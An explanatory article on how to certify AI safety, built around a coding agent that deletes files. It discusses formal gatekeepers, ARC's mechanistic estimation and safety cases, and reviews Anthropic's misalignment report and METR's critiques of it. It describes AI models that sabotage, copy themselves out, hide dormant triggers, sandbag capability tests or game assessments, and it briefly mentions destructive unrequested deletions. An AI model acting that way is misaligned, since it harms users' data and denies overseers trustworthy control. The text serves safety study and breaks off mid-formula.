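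safeNLP, a benchmark in the verification competition, shows this gap on a small scale. Part of it is about recognizing when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists into two classes. The designers generated paraphrases of each question, treated their lists as points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box that contains them. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly, but not that the next user's wording will land in the box, because that depends on the language model that produces the numbers.

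### The guaranteed safe AI program

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research program called guaranteed safe AI. A system in this program has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

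For the coding agent, the world model might describe the customer's files, their backups and the other programs that use them. The specification might require the chance of destroying the only copy of a file to be below one in ten billion per run. The verifier could then provide a full proof or a sound upper limit on the probability. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

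Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare this to bridge building. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4 percent per decade.

One objection is that nobody can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can define harm for one setting at a time, and use several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. Their answer is more convincing for a power grid, where engineers already express safe limits as numbers, than for a general assistant whose users may ask for anything.

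The world model is at least as difficult. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. If a world model correctly predicts the effects of 999,999 out of a million commands but treats junctions, which are links to other folders, as ordinary folders, a verifier that uses it could certify an agent that repeatedly empties junctions.

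Dalrymple and colleagues propose a cautious approach, in which the world model covers every relevant effect and, where feasible, allows for more outcomes than can occur. The model could then allow for a junction leading anywhere, so the agent would have to avoid it, but someone would still have to know that junctions exist. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and cites methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from its environment. If those measurements come from samples, however, they have the same limits as any other test.

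Another objection is that verifiers can't handle networks as large as frontier models. The program would address this with a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system take an action only if the action passes a formal check. The network's internals then don't need to be analyzed, but the check still needs a specification and a world model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. The program originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in the real economy, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that the program would stop building specialized ones and expand its mathematical tools instead. Ammann, who now directs the program,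 reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that this change moved 18 million pounds to the tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, where proofs are usually about ordinary software.

### Proofs about the software around the model

Ordinary software is much easier to verify than a trained network because programmers write it in languages with exact rules. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

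For the coding agent, a lab could prove that the agent's process cannot delete or alter any file outside one folder, whatever the model writes. Suppose every request from the process to the operating system has to pass through a gate. Call a state of the computer good if every file outside the folder is intact, apart from changes made by other programs. The proof has two steps:

1. The state is good when the run begins.
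2. If the state is good and the gate allows a request, the state is still good after the operating system carries out the request.

By induction, the state stays good after any number of requests. The lab has to check the induction step once for each kind of request, such as opening, writing, moving or deleting a file. The proof covers every sequence of requests, including those that a malicious or dormant model would choose, so the number of possible model outputs doesn't matter. The proof would still hold for a model with different weights.

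Trying to write the proof can also expose mistakes in the gate. A simple gate might allow a deletion if the file's path begins with the name of the permitted folder. The second step of the proof then fails because the path may pass through a junction that leads to the user's photos. The programmer could make the gate find the file's true location first, but the proof would still fail if the agent could change the junction between the check and the deletion. A file with two names, one inside the folder and one outside, needs its own rule. Testers might never try these cases, but if the model of the operating system includes them, the proof can't be finished until the gate handles them all.

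The lab could then sign a certificate like this:

> Whatever text the model produces, the agent's process cannot delete or alter a file outside the project folder. We have proved this for version 4 of the gate. We assume that the gate is on, that it controls every request from the process, and that the operating system and hardware behave as described in Annex C. The certificate expires if we change the gate or the operating system.

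This claim covers every input, and no amount of testing could support it. The guarantee would have ruled out the wiped home directories that The Decoder reported, provided the home directory was not the project folder. But it holds only if its assumptions do. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the isolation failed because of a configuration error, which a proof about the gate's code would not have prevented unless it also covered the configuration. A hardware fault or a bug in an unverified part of the operating system could also break the guarantee.

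Even if every assumption holds, the certificate leaves many harms open:

- The agent can delete the wrong files inside the project folder, which is where most of its work takes place.
- If it has network access, it can delete cloud storage, database records or virtual machines.
- It can write a script that deletes other files later, when the user or another program runs it with wider permissions.
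- It can add a bug to the customer's product that destroys data after release.

Suppose the agent would make 100 unrequested deletions a day without the gate, 90 of them outside the project folder. The proof rules out those 90, but the ten inside the folder still add up to 3,650 a year, against a target of less than one. The lab needs other evidence about those deletions.

The lab could also certify against permanent loss of files instead of unrequested deletion. The gate would save a copy of every file before the agent changes or deletes it, and the lab could then prove that the agent's process can't permanently destroy any file in the folder for the next 30 days. This specification doesn't depend on what the user meant. Storing the copies costs money, and the proof has to cover what happens when the disk is full. The simplest solution is to make the gate refuse further changes. An unrequested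 deletion could still interrupt the customer's work, so the lab would have to state in the certificate that it covers only permanent loss.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Formal verification is rare because writing proofs takes so much effort. Ammann notes that larger systems have historically required disproportionately more effort, and expects AI to change that. The lab doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program called a proof checker can examine every step. A correct checker will reject an invalid proof, whether the AI made a mistake or tried to deceive the lab.

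AI can also write verification tools. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers list no incorrect results for it. That is good evidence of quality, but the tool itself has not been proved correct, and another tool with a similar record could still be wrong on the next problem. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because people only have to trust the checker, however complicated the program that found the proof is.

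Certificates would be easier to maintain if proofs took less work. If the lab updates the gate every week, an AI could repair the proof each time, whereas a team of human specialists might need months. The lab could also extend the proof from the gate to more of the operating system, and so prove some of the assumptions in Annex C.

People would still have to judge the specification and the model of the world. Ammann writes that as verification expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the program funds tools to help people examine them. Suppose the lab asks an AI to prove that the agent can't delete files outside the project folder, and the AI leaves junctions out of its model of the operating system. The proof may be flawless and the checker will accept it, but it won't apply to customers' computers, which do have junctions. Someone who knows about junctions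 has to read the model and notice that they are missing.

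## Estimating behavior from the weights instead of from samples

A proof about a network has to assume the worst about every part that nobody can explain, and testing needs billions of runs to support a claim that the failure rate is near one in a billion. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, are looking for a way to calculate from a model's weights how often it will fail. They want a good approximation rather than the certainty of a proof, and they call the result a mechanistic estimate.

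### One hundred checked inputs

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, illustrates the idea with a network that turns n bits into a number. Someone runs it on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate that the average output over all 2^n inputs is 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts from a guess of 0, and has no explanation of how the network works, would return

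100/2^n.

For n = 30, this is about one in ten million. The estimator counts the 100 outputs it has calculated and keeps its starting guess for all the others.

If the 100 inputs were random and the network can output only 0 or 1, the sampler's answer is much better. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 97 percent of all inputs give a 1. But sampling relies on induction. Whatever made the network output 1 on these inputs presumably does so on the rest, though nobody knows what it is. A deductive estimate requires knowing that reason. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and an estimator that has it can also return 1.

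ARC accepts this handicap because, when an event is rare, knowing why the model behaves as it does can be more useful than any number of samples a lab could practically take. ARC also argues that a highly intelligent model may not misbehave in tests designed to tempt it, in which case its behavior in tests is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

Sometimes the mechanistic estimate is better from the start. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example in which each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number. Estimating the average score from 10,000 random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.01. A mechanistic estimate can instead start from the assumption that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the scores are unrelated. This gives an initial estimate of 0, and each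 number checked changes it by only 1/2^30. If the scores behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is around 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003, away from 0, so the initial estimate is about 300 times closer to it than the sampling estimate.

Either assumption could have been false. When ARC wrote, mathematicians had proved only the first. ARC noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

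### Multiplying small probabilities

Knowing how a failure comes about can save an enormous number of samples. ARC imagines a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Observing the behavior once by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. Those estimates would be rough, because each condition occurs only about once per million runs. Using 100 million runs per condition would bring each estimate within about 10 percent and still take only a tiny fraction of 10^18 runs.

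For the coding agent, the conditions might be that the agent issues a destructive command nobody asked for, a monitor misses it, and the gate in front of the operating system lets it through. At 3.65 billion runs a year, a probability of 10^-18 per run means about four deletions in a billion years.

Now suppose the three conditions can share a cause. In 1 percent of the times the agent issues such a command, the folder contains an unusual junction that also misleads the monitor and the gate. The probability of a deletion is then at least 0.01 × 10^-6, or 10^-8. This is ten billion times the first estimate and means about 37 deletions a year, against a target of one. The three million runs would probably not reveal the problem, because they would contain about three destructive commands, with only a 3 percent chance that any of them involved the junction.

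ARC starts from the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, let a, b and c be fair coin tosses, and let a small logic circuit output 1 if "a and b" and "a and c" are both true. Each half is true with probability 1/4, so the presumption gives 1/16. But both halves use a, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three are true, which has probability 1/8. Given an explanation that identifies the shared input, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit. ARC hypothesizes that whenever a mechanistic estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, there is a structural reason of this kind.

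### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's attempt to make this hypothesis precise. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, and let π be an explanation of its structure. The explanation is written for a computer and may be as long and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. An estimator G takes θ and π and estimates the network's average output.

Sampling sets the standard. With 1/ε² random inputs, a sampler has an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. In its first version, the principle claims that every type of network has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, that meet three requirements for every ε:

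- The explanation has a length of at most O(|θ|), meaning at most proportional to the number of weights.
- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), about as long as the sampler needs.
- The error is no larger than the sampler's: (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)].

G must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working test is that G must not rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

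This version is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could simply contain the average output for the estimator to copy. ARC's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x, and to ask for the average output in a randomly chosen context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A 100-bit context allows about 10^30 different questions. An explanation no longer than the weights can't list all the answers, so it has to contain something general about the network. For the coding agent, c could be a customer's project, and x could be everything else that varies from run to run.

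The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some behavior has no explanation shorter than the calculation. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten and happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The estimator can ignore the other 90 bits once an explanation shows they don't matter, but it still has to run the combinations to find the 49 percent. If it has time for only 512 of them, it must count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with 512 runs. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure.

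A lab can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so a further version of the principle, which ARC calls "train and explain", requires an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, using compute proportional to that used for training. The algorithm may need to observe training because a network's structure can be hard to find in its finished weights. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that an estimator can't necessarily detect a backdoor efficiently, so the explanation may have to reveal it.

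### A result for random networks

For one class of networks, ARC's researchers have estimated each network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through functions such as ReLUs. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution.

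A single ReLU neuron shows how a formula can replace samples. If the neuron receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal numbers, its input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by 0.03.

Later layers are harder, because neurons that share inputs are correlated and the outputs of ReLUs are no longer normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, approximates how each layer changes them, and reads off the average at the end. It ignores nearly all cumulants above a chosen order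 K. A higher K takes more computation and, in wide networks, gives a smaller error.

For networks with n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε², so their version is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants. The proof covers networks with polynomials in place of ReLUs, so they tested ReLU networks by experiment. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, their best versions were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and sometimes more, measured in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimized them for the hardware.

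The results for rare events matter more for a certificate. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has an average squared error of about p/N, while a guess of zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero is more accurate than sampling whenever p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on the event that a neuron's value exceeds 3, using about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples would take. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about two in a million. It remained more accurate than all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N.

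If the same 100-fold reduction in computation were possible for the coding agent, a lab could estimate a deletion rate of 2.7 × 10^-10 with about as much computation as 37 million runs. At ten cents a run, that would cost $3.7 million, instead of $1.1 billion for a test without failures. But the result is for random networks, not trained ones like the agent.

### From random networks to a trained agent

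In a wide random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information. ARC explains that in a trained network, specific higher-order relationships can become much more important. For example, suppose two coins are fair and a third shows heads exactly when the first two match. Any two of the three coins are independent, so a method that tracks only pairs would put the chance of three heads at 1/8, when it is actually 1/4. Training could produce relationships like this among dozens of neurons, and an estimator would need information about which ones to track.

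Hilton describes earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. His team estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A method that used the model's internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling applied to the inputs. The activation method used only the last layer, and ARC hopes later methods will use the others.

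Depth can make the algorithm less accurate even in untrained networks. With eight hidden layers at width 256, its highest-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. For K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would raise this limit by a factor of 8³, or 512.

ARC set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to find better methods. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to jamesrahenry, a participant, one team calculated that the standard formula method would have placed about fifth even if exact values replaced all its approximations. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organizers switched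 to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

The estimator also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and no formula describes what customers ask of a coding agent. ARC would learn the distribution of inputs from samples of real data and use deduction only for the model. It reasons that training has optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized ordinary data that way. This is sensible, at least where no attackers are involved. But a sample of real tasks will still miss the rare arrangement of Windows junctions, so the estimate will leave out the deletions it causes.

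Finally, the event needs a mathematical definition. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A lab could build one from a team of language models that investigate each output. The detector can be wrong, like the classifier of harmful runs that a lab might use in a proof, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The estimator would also have to analyze the detector's network and, for an agent, every tool the agent calls, which Hilton agreed sounds "scarily ambitious".

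### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small models trained on simple tasks, gives a sense of how far this work is from frontier models. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
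|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that can compete with sampling |

For the smallest model, the researchers used the weights to work out where it switches from one answer to the other. It should switch where the two numbers are equal, but the actual boundary is slightly off. About one in 13,000 inputs falls between the correct boundary and the actual one, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

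In the model with 432 parameters, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. Most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and the errors from the approximations add up. ARC would consider matching sampling on this model a major research breakthrough. A frontier model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger.

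The compact proof about a transformer with 8,300 parameters had to meet an easier standard. The accuracy it guaranteed was 4.6 percentage points below the transformer's true accuracy, and testing on 100 random inputs would usually have given a closer estimate.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple math problems but can't predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. He thinks good explanations of such behavior very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

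### What a lab could sign

An unnoticed correlation can make a mechanistic estimate wrong by a factor of billions, so the estimate is not a proof. It is not a confidence interval either, because the 95 percent in the 3/n rule comes from choosing test runs at random, and a mechanistic estimate doesn't depend on such a choice.

For random networks, the confidence can come from the random choice of the network instead. If the root mean squared error is 30 percent of the probability p, then by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1/k² of the networks have an error more than k times that large. With k = 4.5, this is just under 5 percent, so for at least 95 percent of the networks the true probability exceeds the estimate by no more than 1.35p. This average over random weights doesn't apply to a commercial model, because training and testing have selected its weights.

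A lab could try the same approach with trained networks. It would train many small agents, estimate each one's deletion rate from the weights, and compare the estimates with measured rates. If ARC's methods worked on such agents, the lab might write:

> We estimate that version 4 of the agent makes an unrequested deletion, as defined by the detector in Annex B, in one of every 100 billion runs. We calculated this from the weights and an explanation recorded during training. For 38 of 40 smaller agents, the same method came within a factor of ten of the measured rate. We assume that the method is equally accurate for this agent and that the explanation omits no common cause of deletions.

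Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the agent would meet its target of 2.7 × 10^-10. But the method missed in two of 40 comparisons, so by the Clopper-Pearson formula, its true miss rate could be 15 percent. The lab can also make these comparisons only for agents that delete data often enough for the deletions to be counted, perhaps once in a million runs. A hidden correlation that adds 10^-8 to the deletion rate would raise the measured rate for such an agent by only 1 percent, which nobody would notice, but it would push the rate for the agent the lab wants to certify to 37 times the target.

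In ARC's main version of the principle, the estimator doesn't check whether the explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable when the explanation comes from an algorithm that observed the training, but a regulator may not trust the lab to have run that algorithm honestly. If the estimator had to verify the explanation, ARC would let it run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights. For a frontier model that factor could be a trillion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

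The method might be more useful for finding reasons not to sign. Hilton gives an example of dormant behavior, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge newspapers convincing enough to trigger it. But an estimator might find three neurons that each respond to one clue, such as the president's name, and that would together cause the bad behavior, without anyone having to find an input that activates all three. Even if the estimated probability were far off, the lab would know about the trigger and could remove it before release. If the analysis finds no trigger, the lab learns much less, because the estimate could be low only because the explanation left the trigger out, as can happen when importance sampling misses a route.

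## Arguing for safety from mixed evidence

A mechanistic estimate, a proof about the gate and a count of clean runs would each cover only part of what the lab in the running example wants to certify. The lab also has non-numerical evidence, such as how it trained the agent and how earlier versions behaved after release. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation combine such mixed evidence in a safety case.

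### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the small claims and why these together imply the large one. The assumptions are whatever the case relies on without showing it.

Suppose the lab claims that its coding agent permanently destroys data nobody asked it to delete less than once a year on average. It could divide this claim by where the data is:

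| Data | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the project folder | The agent's process can't delete it | Proof about the gate | Customers leave the gate on |
| Inside the project folder | The agent's process can't destroy it permanently | Proof that the gate keeps copies for 30 days | Users notice a loss within 30 days |
| Cloud storage and databases | The agent deletes it less than once a year | Clean test runs | The agent acts in real use as it did in tests |

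The lab would use what it knows about training and earlier versions to support the last assumption. But the overall claim may be false even if every row is correct. For example, the agent could write a script that erases an external disk when the user runs it a week later, and the proof about the gate doesn't cover that script. More evidence for the three rows would not reveal this mistake, because it lies in the step from the rows to the overall claim.

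Britain's nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. They spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that operators show the regulator why their platforms were safe instead of only following detailed rules. Britain made this a legal duty in 1992.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. For many years, the aircraft's design had allowed leaking fuel to reach a hot duct. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod without recognizing the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that they had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and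 left many hazards unresolved.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself makes this kind of mistake more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend toward confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and explaining away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer who has to find a way to lose the customer's data may think of the script, instead of just collecting clean runs to fill in the last row of the table.

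### Anthropic's case about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report applies this kind of argument to frontier models. It covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. The risk it considers is that a model with powerful access inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code that would help a future model, and a model copying itself to outside computers. Honest mistakes don't count, so the argument wouldn't cover most unrequested deletions by a coding agent.

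The argument depends on the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, which Mowshowitz examines at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Pervasive misalignment appears on a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment, which includes dormant behavior, appears only under conditions narrow enough that the lab could plausibly have missed it. Mowshowitz objects that "narrow" can be misleading, because the condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. That condition may hold for much of real use.

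Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. For each kind, the expected harm is

(chance that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent).

The total risk is the sum of the three products, plus the risk from pathways not on the list and from deliberately engineered misalignment. People dispute the values in this formula, not the formula itself. Anthropic states the values in words and supports them with eight claims.

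| Claim | What Anthropic claims | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehavior, and judgment about how serious it is |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, training history, tests |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the grounds for Claim 3, and judgment |
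| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Anthropic's safeguards |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Mostly judgment |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | Judgment |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgment about difficulty and motives |

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, each with its own rating:

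- Earlier Anthropic models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment, so the new models are unlikely to have it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behavior was easy to notice. This makes unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely", though Anthropic became less confident in the argument after the break-in at Hugging Face.
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced pervasive misalignment without any sign of it along the way.
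- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits, would probably have found such misalignment, so its presence is unlikely.

The last argument is weaker if training teaches a model to do well on the assessment itself. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but Mowshowitz is more worried, and points out that Claude raised the same concern when it reviewed the risk assessment. Anthropic printed that review in the report.

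The same arguments are weaker for context-dependent misalignment, because behavior that appears rarely leaves fewer traces in training, tests and the record of earlier models. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models aren't capable enough. This is an inability argument, so it needs the same premises about elicitation as any other. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true, but finds its support weak and mostly an appeal to Anthropic's experience. The claim that matters most for untested inputs therefore has weaker support than the claim about misalignment that tests should catch anyway.

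Claim 1 supports several of the others. Nobody has seen severe misalignment, but this is good evidence that there is none only if a misaligned model couldn't hide it. Anthropic tested how well its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, disguise their actions and choose moments to misbehave, and the models did poorly. Mowshowitz replies that these results also come from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on them. He still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

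### Why "very low" became "low"

Besides evaluation awareness, Anthropic lists three limitations of its case. Its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. When it published the report, Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and those attacks bear directly on Claim 2.

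Anthropic judges that the claims still imply a very low risk from the pathways on its list, but it rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating and notes that Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could not have been "very low" in any case.

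Anthropic deserves credit for the change, since a rating that never changed in light of bad news would be worthless. But it added the extra caution after finishing the argument, to allow for the argument being wrong. It didn't say how large this allowance was, so a reader can't tell whether the incidents doubled the estimated risk or multiplied it by 100.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic had made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated each claim separately for the quality of its reasoning, the information Anthropic supplied, and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed with the overall conclusion and found the information sufficient, but reported significant issues with the reasoning.

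Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to judge what Opus 4.6 could do on its own, and METR did not expect the survey to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR also thought that the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 might be too large for the older model's good record to provide strong assurance about the new one. Finally, METR knew of low-severity misaligned behavior that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

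METR criticized the reasoning but could still agree with the conclusion, partly because it had evidence from after the release. It wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. METR (2026) had written the same about an earlier draft, dated February 11. Someone certifying the model before its release would not have had this evidence, so their case would have been weaker than METR's.

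METR also reviewed the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. Reviewers in this position can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence they are given, but not whether the company left something out. METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research.

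### Perfect or dormant

METR uses the weeks after a model's release as evidence of safety. This resembles the reasoning that failed for the Nimrod aircraft, when engineers stopped looking for hazards because it had a long record of flights. A simple calculation shows when such a record should count as evidence.

Suppose that before any tests, the signer gives the coding agent a 1 percent chance of being perfect, meaning that it never makes an unrequested deletion. The signer gives another 1 percent to a dormant fault, which causes deletions only in real use. The remaining 98 percent goes to an ordinary fault, with every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent then completes 100,000 clean test runs. A perfect agent and a dormant one were both certain to do so, while the chance for an agent with an ordinary fault was

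∫ (from 0 to 1) (1 − p)^100,000 dp = 1/100,001.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

| Agent | Before the test | Chance of 100,000 clean runs | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 49.98% |
| Dormant fault | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 49.98% |
| Ordinary fault | 98% | 1/100,001 | 0.0000098 | 0.05% |

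The test has almost ruled out an ordinary fault, but a perfect agent and one whose fault stays dormant during testing are still equally likely, and another billion clean test runs would not change that.

If the signer could exclude dormant faults from the start, and assigned 99 percent probability to ordinary ones, the same test would raise the probability of perfection from 1 to 99.9 percent. This is why reliability researchers became interested in perfection. A bound such as 3/n allows more failures as the number of future runs grows, whereas a perfect program never fails, however many runs there are. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines evidence that a program has no faults with its record of failure-free runs.

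The result depends heavily on the assumption about ordinary faults. Treating all failure rates as equally likely gives almost no weight to very small ones, which are the hardest to detect. Suppose the signer instead puts the 99 percent on a failure rate of exactly one in a million. An agent with that rate has a 90 percent chance of passing the test, so a pass raises the probability of perfection only from 1 to 1.1 percent. To address this, Strigini and Povyakalo looked for predictions that stay pessimistic even when nobody can specify the starting probabilities in detail.

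In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) applied the idea to systems with two safeguards. Butler and Finelli had warned against multiplying the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same inputs. But if one of them is perfect, it never fails at all, so

rate of joint failure ≤ (failure rate of one) × (chance that the other is imperfect),

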